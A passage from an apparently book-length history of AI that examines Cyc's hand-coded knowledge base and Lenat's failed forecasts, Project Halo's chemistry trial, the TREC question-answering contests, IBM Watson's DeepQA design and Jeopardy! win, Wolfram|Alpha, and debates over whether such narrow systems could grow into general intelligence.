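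Cyc's staff saved a great deal of work by generalizing. Ten thousand kinds of living things make about a hundred million pairs, and for each pair a program might need the fact that nothing belongs to both. The staff covered all the pairs with one rule, that two groups in the biological classification do not overlap unless one is a subgroup of the other.

Cyc could then chain axioms together. Suppose someone asks whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction, as QA2 did. It reaches a contradiction using six axioms, including that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, and that people smile when someone they love accomplishes something. Because each axiom holds only most of the time, the result is a good argument that the person is smiling,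 but not a proof.

#### Noses and hearts

One of Cyc's axioms was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Like nearly everything in the knowledge base, it was true by default, so Cyc relied on it unless there was a better argument against it. It also belonged to a context, a group of statements that share assumptions. Here the assumptions were that the people involved are more or less healthy, sighted and past infancy, and that there is enough light.

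If Ann is facing Bob across a table, the axiom implies that, in the ordinary context, she can see his nose but not his heart.

Then the lights go out. The context for total darkness contains the statement "You cannot see anything", which would contradict the axiom about noses if Cyc imported that axiom unchanged. But when Cyc brings a statement into a new context, it must add any assumptions that the new context does not share, so the axiom becomes "If there is enough light, you can see people's noses." Since there is no light, nothing follows from the axiom, and the only remaining argument is that Ann cannot see Bob's nose.

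Suppose that Ann is a surgeon and Bob is on the operating table with his chest open. The default about hearts is now wrong. A context for heart surgery can include the statement that surgeons see their patients' hearts, and Cyc uses that statement instead because it is more specific. Whether Ann can see Bob's nose depends on whether a surgical drape covers his face, and someone would have to enter a statement about drapes before Cyc could take that into account.

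#### Weighing arguments

Lenat's team at first gave each statement a number for how certain it was. This became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because a meaningless difference between 0.99982 and 0.99981 could decide an answer. The team switched to comparing statements directly, for example by recording that the default rule about noses fails more often than the one about hearts.

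When defaults conflicted, Cyc gathered the arguments for and against each answer and used further rules to choose between them. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in the city of Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc selects Basque, because a fact about Vitoria is more specific than a fact about Spain.

All this made the combinatorial explosion worse. Lenat and Marcus estimated that a single step of reasoning from everything in the knowledge base could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. Cyc used specialized reasoning programs to deal with this, about 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One of them worked out every chain of "is located in" facts in advance, so that Cyc could look up whether Austin was in the Milky Way. A general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat noticed that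 more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. He switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

People supplied Cyc with shortcuts as well as facts. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff showed its reasoning to experts, asked how the experts avoided all those steps, and often wrote another specialized program based on the answer.

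### The forecasts and the count

By 1995 Cyc had about a million hand-written axioms, the number Lenat had set out to reach, and had taken 100 person-years of work. Lenat wrote that Cyc was nearing the point where it could support machine learning and language understanding, and that his hopes for both over the next ten years were "very high". This forecast is too vague to score, but he made more precise ones before and after it.

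| Forecast made in | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | After about a million axioms, learning takes over from the mid-1990s | Cyc had a million by 1995, and people went on entering them |
| 1991 | At about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995, reading becomes the easier way to add knowledge | Cyc had about a tenth of that number in 1995 |
| 2001 | With the public's help, Cyc has 100 million facts by 2007, about as many as a typical person | Cyc had about 30 million by the early 2020s |
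| 2001 | By about 2011 Cyc has learned what humanity knows and starts on experiments of its own | It did neither |

The number of statements Lenat thought necessary grew a hundredfold in seventeen years. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary of the project based on decades of papers and interviews, gives the final totals as 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, or nearly $7 a rule.

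Cyc ended up with thirty times as many statements as the original plan called for, and learning still had not replaced entry by hand. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus mentioned tools that sped up the work, but a person still checked every axiom before it went in. Lenat had called the number of axioms a red herring in 1995, because one general rule can replace a million specific ones. This is true, but it leaves no way to tell when Cyc had enough knowledge to test the forecast.

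In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat said that Cyc was ready to sell partly because of its "doneness". He thought most of the knowledge left to add belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. Cyc had been helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, and in work for financial firms it had flagged a possible case of insider trading by inferring that two people who once sat next to each other must know each other. This was the kind of common sense that expert systems lacked. But for each new customer, Cyc's staff interviewed specialists, read the customer's documents and entered what they found, much as the builders of expert systems had done.

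Lenat's predictions about other methods also failed. He wrote in 1995 that he had taken on Cyc reluctantly, after it became clear that existing approaches to language understanding and machine learning "would probably never scale up". Language models later did scale up, without starting from a hand-written store of common sense.

### Project Halo: seventy pages of chemistry

Outsiders seldom had a chance to compare Cyc with anything else, but they got one when Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, set out to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer science questions and explain its answers. According to *Project Halo Update*, Vulcan began by asking AI experts to encode 70 pages of the syllabus for advanced placement chemistry, a college-level course that Americans take in high school. This pilot started in 2002, and the results came out by 2004.

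Three teams took part: Cycorp, the company Lenat had formed to continue Cyc; the research institute SRI International, with partners; and a firm called Ontoprise. They had four months to enter the chemistry. Vulcan then locked the systems on its own servers and released 100 new questions, which the teams had two weeks to translate into their systems' formal languages. A committee checked that nobody had added extra help. The trial therefore tested the systems' reasoning, not their ability to read English.

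Three chemistry professors graded the answers. Most of them gave every system more than 40 percent for correctness, roughly equivalent to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, where the average student got 2.82. This comparison is generous to the systems because it extrapolates from 70 pages to the whole course, and because students, unlike the systems, have to read the questions themselves. The systems still did better than Vulcan had expected, since it had made the test hard to expose their weaknesses.

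Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of its rivals', yet its system finished slightly behind the one Ontoprise had built from scratch. On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise scored about 70 percent and Cycorp just over 50. Part of that gap arose because Cycorp's program sometimes eliminated the options it could disprove and gave several answers, which earned no credit. Cycorp did slightly better than its rivals on the longer, mostly numerical questions.

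A third set of questions went a little beyond the syllabus and required some common sense, which should have given Cyc an advantage, but SRI clearly did better there too. SRI had brought in professional chemists to help prepare the knowledge, and the other teams said afterwards that they would do the same if they started again. Chemistry is not the best subject for demonstrating common sense, and Cycorp's engineers may have failed to connect their new material to the old. But Lenat had argued that a broad base of knowledge would make each new subject easier, and in this trial it made no measurable difference.

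Some failures showed that the systems could also be brittle within a subject. One question asked for the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. The first gives the number of oxygen atoms in a molecule, and the second gives the number of molecules. All three systems contained the relevant facts, but none had a procedure for working out the difference, and they all did badly.

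The explanations were also disappointing. Cyc justified every step of its answers, sometimes for more than 16 pages. The graders found few errors in these justifications but complained that trivial steps obscured the chemistry.

Encoding the 70-page syllabus cost each team about 10,000 dollars a page, or 700,000 dollars in total, and produced a system that got about half the questions right. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost 10 million dollars, and a modest library of 1,000 such books would cost 10 billion. Even if better tools cut the cost tenfold, the library would still cost a billion dollars, and someone would have to keep it up to date. Lenat's plan depended on learning taking over from manual entry before the cost grew that large.

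Vulcan's organizers agreed that the cost had to fall a lot. For the next stage they built AURA, a system that let physicists, chemists and biologists enter knowledge themselves, without specialists in logic, though the knowledge still had to be entered by people.

### Wrong method, too little knowledge or too much secrecy

Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha, thinks that Lenat relied too heavily on logic. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, he says that Cyc had to reason about a machine as someone in the Middle Ages would, working out that pushing one part down pulls another up, when an equation would give the answer directly. He also argues that language models have learned a great deal of common sense from patterns in text, which suggests that common sense does not require a formal logical structure.

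Wolfram spent the same forty years on a competing approach and never managed to use Cyc, so his verdict on the system deserves some caution. His point about language models does not depend on that verdict. Lenat saw no alternative to entering common sense by hand, but language models turned out to be one. This does not prove that Lenat's method could never have worked.

Defenders of Cyc can argue that it needed more knowledge, as Lenat's rising targets imply. Lenat and Marcus admit that the knowledge base was often not deep or broad enough. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether such a system mainly lacks content or a better design. Nobody can rule out that learning would have taken off at 300 million statements. But if Cyc had been getting close, the cost of adding knowledge should have dropped steeply as the program took over more of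 the work. The cost per statement did fall about sevenfold after 2010, though many of the later statements probably came from customers' business rules, which are much easier to write down than common sense.

The most common explanation for Cyc's lack of influence is secrecy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who worked with Lenat at the end of Lenat's life, thinks the biggest problem for academics was that the system was proprietary. Wolfram recalls that Lenat promised him access several times but never provided it, and eventually said he worried Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus". *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because Cyc was closed.

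Secrecy kept outsiders from checking what Cyc could do, and it may have deprived the project of users and helpers. Cycorp released a free subset in 2001 and a larger version for researchers, but neither led to any notable application, and it later withdrew both. However, secrecy cannot explain why, even inside Cycorp, where the staff had the whole system, Cyc did not learn by itself as forecast. That leaves the method or the amount of knowledge as the explanation.

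### Lenat's defence

Lenat never accepted that Cyc had failed. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) presented Cyc as an alternative to machine learning, which the company said needs large amounts of data, finds correlations rather than causes, and cannot explain its results. Others defended the project on narrower grounds. Ken Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University whose group used Cyc's notation for decades, told Marcus that no other large knowledge base could express as wide a range of human thoughts. Marcus considered Cyc an important experiment that "never fully gelled", neither a success nor a failure.

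Lenat died in August 2023, a month after he and Marcus published their paper on what language models could learn from Cyc. They argued that such models are trained to produce plausible text, which is not always correct. In an exchange with them, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It had also given a doctor a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist. With Cyc, a user can keep asking "Why?" and trace every step back to a stored statement and its source.

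The Romeo mistake came from an early chatbot and is a poor guide to later ones. The argument about tracing is stronger, because in medicine or law people need to check how a system reached its answer. But a complete trace does not make the answer true. If each of ten steps holds 95 percent of the time, and the exceptions are independent, all ten hold only about 60 percent of the time. Lenat and Marcus recognized this problem and suggested that Cyc and language models could check each other. A language model's claim would be suspect if Cyc found no argument for it, and a Cyc conclusion would be suspect if nothing like it appeared in anything people had written.

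They also conceded that chatbots were faster than Cyc, better at English and able to talk about almost anything, and proposed several ways to combine the two. Cyc could generate millions or billions of statements too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, and developers could train language models on them. A language model could, in turn, translate ordinary text into Cyc's notation.

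Cyc's team had already tried this with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They asked it to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result amazed them until they noticed that it had the date, not the person, touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought that even a garbled translation might be close enough for Cyc to repair, which would let Cyc take in text one sentence at a time. Under this plan, a language model would do much of the reading that Lenat had once expected a million axioms to make possible.

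## Watson and Wolfram|Alpha: answering questions on any subject, 1999 to 2011

Lenat's staff wrote down facts that people rarely bother to state. Other researchers started from existing text in newspapers, encyclopedias and web pages, so the programs that searched it had to handle sentences written for people.

### The TREC contests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the first question-answering contest at TREC, its annual text-search evaluation, in 1999. Entrants received a large collection of documents and a list of questions such as "How many calories are there in a Big Mac?" The best systems answered more than two thirds of the questions. But according to NIST's *Overview* of the contest, simple word matching was enough when an answer could run to 250 characters. A program could then return a whole passage that contained the answer. With a limit of 50 characters,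 it needed more sophisticated methods to pick out the phrase itself.

The best score fell from about 70 percent to about 65 percent the next year. Voorhees (2001), in *The TREC Question Answering Track*, still considered this a significant improvement, because the questions now came from real users and were considerably harder. NIST kept making the contest harder, so its scores cannot be read as a trend. In 2005, questions came in series (Voorhees and Dang, *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*). "Where is his tomb?" followed a question about the first Imam of Shiite Islam, and a program had to work out whom "his" referred to. Teams had a week to run their programs on 362 short-answer questions. Each answer needed a supporting document, and answers with extra words did not count.

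IBM's entry that year came third, with 33 percent. The winner, from a Texas company called Language Computer Corporation, scored 71 percent, and the runner-up scored 67 percent.

### A quiz show as a test

In 2006 David Ferrucci, an IBM computer scientist, proposed building a program that could beat the champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. The host reads a clue, and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may respond. A correct response adds the clue's value to the contestant's total, and a wrong one subtracts it. Contestants phrase their responses as questions, such as "What is Chicago?", which is easy for a program.

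Jeopardy! clues are much less direct than TREC questions. In a category called Rhyme Time, "It's where Pele stores his ball" leads to "soccer locker". Clues also range very widely. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different words for the type of answer required, such as "country" or "maneuver". The 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. BASEBALL's builders had written a routine for each kind of thing a user might ask about, which clearly would not work for so many types.

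Ferrucci's group studied whether the project was feasible and concluded at the end of 2006 that it would take three to five years. Ferrucci recalled that most people at IBM did not think the project was possible. The group was more optimistic because automated reasoning had improved, computers had become powerful enough, and a lot of partly organized data now existed. None of these reasons was a measured trend, but the forecast specified an event and a range of dates, which few earlier forecasts did.

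### Deciding whether to answer

Because a wrong answer costs money, a contestant has to judge which clues to attempt. IBM's program, Watson, gave each answer a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that the answer was right, and attempted a clue only if the score reached a threshold. When the team raised the threshold, Watson attempted fewer clues but answered a larger share of them correctly.

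Ferrucci and colleagues show why accurate confidence scores matter with two imaginary systems that would each get 40 of 100 clues right if they attempted them all. The first has perfect confidence scores, so its 40 correct answers all rank above its 60 wrong ones. If it attempts only its top 50, it gets 40 right, a precision of 80 percent. The second system's scores are meaningless, so it gets about 20 right whichever 50 clues it attempts. Its precision stays at about 40 percent, which is too low to play the game, even though it has the same answers as the first.

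The team aimed to attempt about 70 percent of the clues with more than 80 percent precision, answering each in three seconds or less. That meant at least 56 correct answers per 100 clues. In the nearly 2,000 past games the team analyzed, winners typically answered between 40 and 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 percent with 92 percent precision, or about 57 correct answers per 100 clues.

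These figures understate what the champions knew. A winner had to beat two other people to the buzzer to answer a clue, whereas Watson's test figures count every clue it would have attempted. A person who answered 45 percent of the clues in a real game may have known the answers to many more.

### Thirteen percent

Before designing anything new, the team measured how well existing programs handled the clues. IBM already had a question answerer called PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years and which scored about 33 percent at TREC. The team spent four weeks adapting it and ran it on 500 clues chosen at random from the previous 15 years. Although the documents it could search contained the answers to more than 90 percent of the clues, PIQUANT got 13 percent right. It got fewer than half right even among the 5 percent of clues on which it was most confident.

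The team also tried OpenEphyra, a program developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, with very little adaptation. It had answered 45 percent of a set of TREC questions correctly, but it got fewer than 15 percent of the clues right.

These results measure the programs' narrowness, which was rarely done in this period. Both the programs and the clues were open-domain. The main change was in how people had worded the questions, and it was enough to cut each program's score by more than half. The railway clerk would also find *Jeopardy!* clues harder than plain questions, but she could get used to them without help from engineers.

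The size of the drop is less certain than the drop itself. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning would have raised the scores. OpenEphyra scored its 45 percent on questions from 2002, with the help of a live web search. *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track*, by Dang, Kelly and Lin, reports that a related entry from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Karlsruhe scored only 21 percent in the 2007 contest. A fall from 21 percent to under 15 would be much smaller. The team also did not test the program that had scored 71 percent in 2005. The clues may also have been harder, a question the team's later work helps to settle.

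### How Watson answered a clue

The team first tried adding published methods to the old design, without much success. At the end of 2007 they adopted a new design, DeepQA, built on the assumption that no single method would ever be reliable. Many methods would each propose or judge answers, and a final step would learn how much weight to give each method.

Watson could not use the internet during a game, so the team loaded its text beforehand. They began with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. A program then found web pages related to each document, cut them into short passages and kept the most informative ones.

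One of the paper's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The first stage, question analysis, worked out the clue's grammar and looked for the focus, the part that the answer could replace to make a statement. In this clue the focus is "He", which also indicates that the answer is a male person. Watson could also split a complicated clue into smaller ones. For a clue about the northernmost of four countries that had no diplomatic relations with the United States, it could first find the four countries and then compare their latitudes.

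Watson then sent several versions of the clue to several search engines and databases, and took possible answers from the titles and passages that came back. This produced several hundred candidates, most of them wrong. The aim was to avoid missing the right answer, because no later stage could recover it. The correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues.

Watson could look up an answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues, because it had to recognize which relation the clue described and also have a database that recorded that relation. For *Jeopardy!*, databases were useful mainly for checking candidate answers that came from ordinary text.

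A filter then applied quick tests, such as whether a candidate was the right type of thing, and let about 100 through. Watson added each remaining candidate's name to the clue and searched again. When it added "Nixon", it found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

#### Nixon or Ford

More than 50 scoring programs, or scorers, then judged the evidence. The passage about the pardon contains two presidents, and both are candidates. Three of the scorers compared them as follows:

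| Scorer | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The words that the clue and the passage have in common, with more weight on rare words | Nixon and Ford score almost the same |
| Matching sequence | The longest similar stretch of text, such as the date | Nixon and Ford score almost the same |
| Logical form | Who did what to whom | Nixon scores higher |

The first two scorers can't separate the candidates because the passage matches the clue equally well for either name. It would contain the same words and date even if it read "Nixon pardoned Ford". The third scorer diagrams the grammar and meaning of both the clue and the passage. In the passage, Ford pardons Nixon. The clue is about someone who was pardoned, so only Nixon fits.

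BASEBALL had made the same distinction in 1961, when it worked out from "Who beat the Yankees" that the Yankees were the losers. BASEBALL failed if its grammar routine failed, but Watson used this analysis as one source of evidence among more than 50, so it could still answer correctly if the analysis was wrong.

Other scorers checked dates and places. One clue was about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, and the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. Watson could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Another clue was about the country that shares Chile's longest land border. Simple search favored Bolivia, because the news had often reported a border dispute between Chile and Bolivia. Geographical evidence and passages that matched the clue better favored Argentina, the correct answer.

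#### One number from many scores

Watson could now have hundreds of thousands of scores for a single clue. It first merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A statistical model then combined the scores to rank the answers and assign each a confidence. The team trained this model on old clues with known answers, so it gave more weight to scorers that had tended to favor correct answers. Separate models handled special types of clue, because a scorer that works well on plain facts may be useless on puns. Watson pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the top answer was high enough, given the state of the game.

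Lenat's team had also tried attaching numbers to their statements, but stopped because people were making them up. Watson's numbers came from thousands of past clues, and its team could test them on new clues. This approach requires a large existing collection of the right kind of questions and answers, which Watson's team had from a long-running quiz show.

### Watson's scores, and its return to TREC

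By the end of 2008, Watson was attempting 70 percent of the test clues with about 70 percent precision, but it took two hours per clue on a single processor. The team divided the work among some 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds. By 2010, Watson was still attempting 70 percent of the clues, but its precision had reached about 85 percent. It therefore answered roughly 60 clues in 100 correctly, compared with 13 for PIQUANT. This met the accuracy target, but Watson had not quite reached the speed target yet. In practice games against former contestants, it won 64 percent.

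The improvement came from more than 5,500 experiments and much work on particular errors. One clue was about a 1918 headline that announced the "end of" something with an exclamation point. An early version of Watson answered "a sentence" instead of World War I. After studying the mistake, the team gave more weight to dates. When a team member sorted the test clues by date, the team found that Watson did worse on clues written after 2002, because the show had made them more playful.

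The team also tested whether the new design could go back to TREC questions. They did this in 2008 and again in 2010.

| System | Correct on TREC questions | Correct on *Jeopardy!* clues |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | about 33% | 13% |
| OpenEphyra | 45% | under 15% |
| DeepQA, 2008 | about 35%, rising to over 60% after adaptation | over 50% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 51%, rising to 67% after adaptation | slightly above 67% |

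In 2008 the unadapted system did worse on TREC questions than on clues, although TREC questions are much simpler in form. The difficulty of the clues alone is therefore unlikely to explain PIQUANT's low score. Programs prepared for either type of question were less accurate on the other.

The adaptation took a few weeks. Developers added parts of PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that recognized the answer types common at TREC, and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. The adapted system then beat both older programs on the test they had been designed for. It scored 67 percent, below the 71 percent that the best entrants had scored in 2005 and 2007, though possibly on different questions.

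DeepQA was therefore less narrow than its predecessors. It was much easier to adapt, and by 2010 it answered about half of the TREC questions correctly without adaptation. But engineers chose the new task, supplied the new parts and collected the training questions, and the experiment covered only a move from one kind of short factual question to another.

### The match

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful contestants, in January 2011, and the three episodes aired in February. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. At the end of 2006, Ferrucci's group had forecast that the work would take three to five years, and it took just over four.

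Watson's winning margin exaggerates how much better it was at answering. When all three players know the answer, the fastest to buzz gets the money. According to Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, Watson could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds of the signal when its confidence was high. Human champions can sometimes match that by anticipating the signal, but they risk a penalty if they press too early. In one round Watson was first on 24 of 30 clues. IBM's researchers acknowledged that the result might have stayed open until the last clue if Jennings had found a particular bonus square.

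Ferrucci and colleagues pointed out before the match that one or two games are too few to measure a system's accuracy. Their tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are better evidence, and Watson's results in them were also in the range of human winners. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that the host has to explain, which favored Watson in the match. The tests left out the same kinds of clues.

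### "What is Toronto?????"

Watson's most famous mistake came in the final round of the first game, in which every contestant must write down a response. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, whose two largest airports are O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered Toronto, with five question marks to show its low confidence.

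Ferrucci explained that category names are weak evidence. Markoff quotes him as saying that the answers in a category about U.S. cities can turn out to be countries, European cities or mayors. Watson had therefore learned in training not to rely much on category names. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* adds two more of his suggested explanations, that several American towns are called Toronto and that the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League.

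Watson's answer was wrong, but its confidence score was appropriately low. Stephen Baker, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, put the score at 14 percent for Toronto and 11 percent for Chicago (quoted in Mind Matters, 2019). eWeek put it at about 30 percent. By either account, Watson was more likely to be wrong than right. It had bet only $947, and Baker notes that it would not have pressed the buzzer for an ordinary clue.

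Watson ranked Toronto first, though with low confidence, because it did not treat the category as a requirement. Across thousands of old clues, the category had not been one on average. Watson had databases that could have placed Toronto in Canada and scorers that could compare locations. A person would see that the clue is about a city, look at the category, and exclude every city outside the United States. A statistical rule that is right on average can still fail where a person would easily see the reason for an exception.

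### Wolfram|Alpha and computed answers

Stephen Wolfram's company launched Wolfram|Alpha in 2009. Like Watson, it takes questions in ordinary English on many subjects, but it computes the answer instead of searching documents for it. Wolfram explained in *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha*, written a few weeks before the match aired, that the system converts the question into a precise formal expression and evaluates it using data that his staff have collected and checked.

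Suppose someone asks how many times larger the population of France is than that of Belgium. A system like Watson needs a passage that gives the ratio, and there may not be one. Wolfram|Alpha can look up the two populations and divide. Wolfram wrote that most of the answers it computed had never been worked out or written down before.

Wolfram rightly presented this as a radically different approach from Watson's. It was more like LUNAR, which forty years earlier had turned a geologist's question into a small program and run it on a table of data on moon rocks. Wolfram|Alpha had vastly more tables, along with formulas and live data, but people still had to prepare each new subject area. Wolfram said most of the work was checking data, adding experts' knowledge and algorithms, and extending the grammar that interprets questions. His staff had tried extracting facts automatically from text,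 but at most about 80 percent were correct, so they mostly used the results as a starting point for experts.

This was entry by hand, as with Cyc, but the material was easier. Population tables already existed in an agreed format, whereas a common-sense fact, such as that barns do not have heads, had to be thought of before anyone could enter it.

#### Jeopardy! with a search engine

Wolfram did not enter his own system in a test on *Jeopardy!* clues. He reported that it had data on about three quarters of the people, places and things that come up in the clues, though this fell far short of being able to answer them. He wrote that there was "no doubt" that it would eventually do such tasks, but gave no date. He correctly predicted that IBM's system should be able to win.

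His staff tried ordinary search engines on a random sample from about 200,000 clues. They typed in each clue without quotation marks and excluded websites about the show. They then checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the titles and extracts on the first page of results, and whether it appeared in the full document behind the top link.

On Ask, the answer was on the results page for 68 percent of the clues and in the top document for 51 percent. For Bing the figures were 63 and 65 percent. Wikipedia's own search did much worse, at 23 and 29 percent. The figure for the top document can be higher because the results page shows only a short extract from each document.

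For most clues, an ordinary search engine could return results containing the answer, which a knowledgeable person could then recognize. Picking out the answer automatically was much harder. When Wolfram's staff took the title of the first result as the answer, they were right about 20 percent of the time with the best search engines.

That is better than PIQUANT's 13 percent, and it took almost no work. The comparison isn't quite fair, because PIQUANT searched a fixed collection of text, while the search engines had the whole web as it stood several years later. Still, it suggests that much of what PIQUANT's builders had added for TREC was of little use elsewhere. It also shows that Watson's advance came mostly from its scorers and confidence estimates. Its search found the right answer for 85 percent of clues, but among hundreds of wrong ones, which is perhaps not so far ahead of a good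 search engine.

#### The Atlantic or the Pacific

A reader named Marko replied to Wolfram that he had asked Wolfram|Alpha "which has the greater area, the atlantic or the pacific?" The system ignored the first half of the question and returned a page of data about both oceans, including their areas and bordering countries. When he asked whether Cyprus was in the Atlantic or the Pacific, it returned much the same page, including the relative saltiness of the two oceans. For the query "not big", it returned a definition of "not".

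Taliesin Beynon of Wolfram's company answered that Wolfram|Alpha could have trouble interpreting longer questions. When it could not interpret one fully, it sometimes displayed related information, because users preferred that to a message saying it had not understood. He argued that requiring an exact interpretation was a strength, since Watson's looser matching could produce nonsense. Marko objected that a system that discards half the question does not require an exact interpretation.

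Beynon was right about the questions that Wolfram|Alpha did interpret, because it could compute exact answers to them and Watson could not. But the ocean question only required comparing two numbers, both of which the system had. The weak point was translating English into a formal expression, as it had been for BASEBALL, which could not handle comparisons either. Other readers typed in clues from the match. Wolfram|Alpha returned "World War II" for the clue about Chicago's airports, and information about the profession of author for a clue about the author of *Dracula*.

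### Learning a new task from one sentence

A clue that the host has to explain is a small test of learning. In one such category, the host tells the contestants that they will see a word made of two state postal abbreviations and must name the states. For "Vain", the answer is Virginia and Indiana. Contestants who have never seen this kind of puzzle can solve it as soon as the host finishes explaining it.

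IBM and the producers had excluded these clues from the match. Watson received its clues as text and could not hear the host. Even a typed copy of the explanation would not have been enough, because Watson had no stage that turned an instruction into a new procedure. It could handle Rhyme Time because its builders had prepared for that category. Someone would have had to write another routine for postal abbreviations.

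Wolfram|Alpha had the same limitation. It showed users how it had interpreted a question and let them choose another meaning for an ambiguous word, which improved on BASEBALL's printed specification list. But Marko could not explain what "which has the greater area" meant and have the program apply that explanation to lakes. His complaint could help only if an employee read it and changed the program. Another reader pointed out that users could not ask either system to run a computation they had designed and then tell it what to do with the result.

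Ferrucci told Markoff that he wanted something like the computer in *Star Trek*, which can take follow-up questions and ask its own. His team's next system, for medicine, was meant to work interactively. In Communications of the ACM's *Weighing Watson's Impact*, he said that extending the approach beyond one domain would require a system that could learn from context, its users and its own failures. In 2011, his team had yet to do this research.

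## The argument over whether Watson could grow into a general intelligence, 2008 to 2014

People who followed AI disagreed about whether a system like Watson could develop into the kind of learner Ferrucci had in mind. Some expected general intelligence to come from giving narrow systems more abilities and connecting them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build a general system, thought a general intelligence would have to be a different kind of machine, though it might use some of Watson's techniques. Others saw little in Watson to build on because they considered it a search engine with some extras.

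### A search engine with extras

The day after the last episode aired, The New Atlantis (2011), an American journal on technology and society, described Watson as "essentially search engine technology" with some basic language processing added. Its evidence was Wolfram's results with ordinary search engines and a list of Watson's mistakes. In the category "Beatles People", Watson answered "Maxwell's silver hammer", which is not a person. For a clue about entering a private place to listen to conversations, it gave "eavesdropper" a confidence of 79 percent and "eavesdropping", the right answer, only 49 percent. The writer thought a human player who could see Watson's candidate answers and discard the ones that made no sense would be unbeatable.

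Garry Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue, took a similar view. *Kasparov on Watson* quotes him as calling Watson "an incremental advance" that mined data slightly better than Google did.

The mistakes show that Watson often failed to work out what kind of thing a clue called for. But the article greatly underestimated the language processing. Wolfram's staff, using only search engines, got far fewer clues right than Watson. A reader of the journal objected that finding a page that contains the answer is vastly different from producing the answer. The writer replied that Watson applied existing methods to a new subject, and that IBM's biggest accomplishment was the idea of putting a computer on *Jeopardy!* PIQUANT's 13 percent counts against this reply, because that program also applied existing methods to the clues.

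Another reader thought IBM had mainly shown that its team could take a subject, measure how badly the program did, and refine the program until it performed like an expert. That seems right, and it means the team could apply its skill to a new subject, but the program would not master that subject by itself.

### A hundred tasks, or a thousand

In May 2013, a participant in an online discussion asked why everyone called Watson narrow when the list of jobs it could help with kept growing. The participant suggested that connecting it to a self-driving car might produce a taxi that made small talk, gave advice on a suspicious mole, reviewed the passenger's investments and helped with a faulty phone. When someone joked that this made four abilities, the participant asked whether 100 would be enough, or 1,000.

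If general intelligence means the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, a system that beats people at 1,000 tasks but needs engineers before it can attempt the next one is still narrow, like the timetable program with its fifty railways. The participant thought this definition unfair, because most people are also bad at adapting to new fields. People do take years to learn a profession, but another participant pointed out that Watson could not play Parcheesi, a board game that a child can learn in a few minutes from the rules on the box, until someone wrote a new module for it.

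Someone else tried to estimate how many tasks there are. Suppose driving and knitting, which both use spatial skills, differ in ten ways. If a task can be like either one in each of these ways, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible tasks that use the same skills. With ten such groups of skills, the total is 2^100, which is more than a million trillion trillion. The estimate rests on rough assumptions, as its author admitted, but engineers clearly could not prepare a system for that many tasks one at a time. A third person was more hopeful and argued that if a few skills cover so many tasks, a system that learned both driving and knitting from scratch might be able to learn nearly everything else. By both arguments, the number of tasks seems to matter much less than whether the system learned its skills.

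Watson is probably the best evidence for joining narrow parts together. Communications of the ACM quotes Ferrucci as saying that the key was to let people develop algorithms independently while regularly testing them together. The combination was much better than any of its parts. But all the parts helped with one job, answering a clue, and the team could use old clues to decide how much weight to give each part. There is no comparable way to combine a driving program with a quiz program. The taxi would have several separate abilities, none of which would help if a passenger wanted to teach it Parcheesi.

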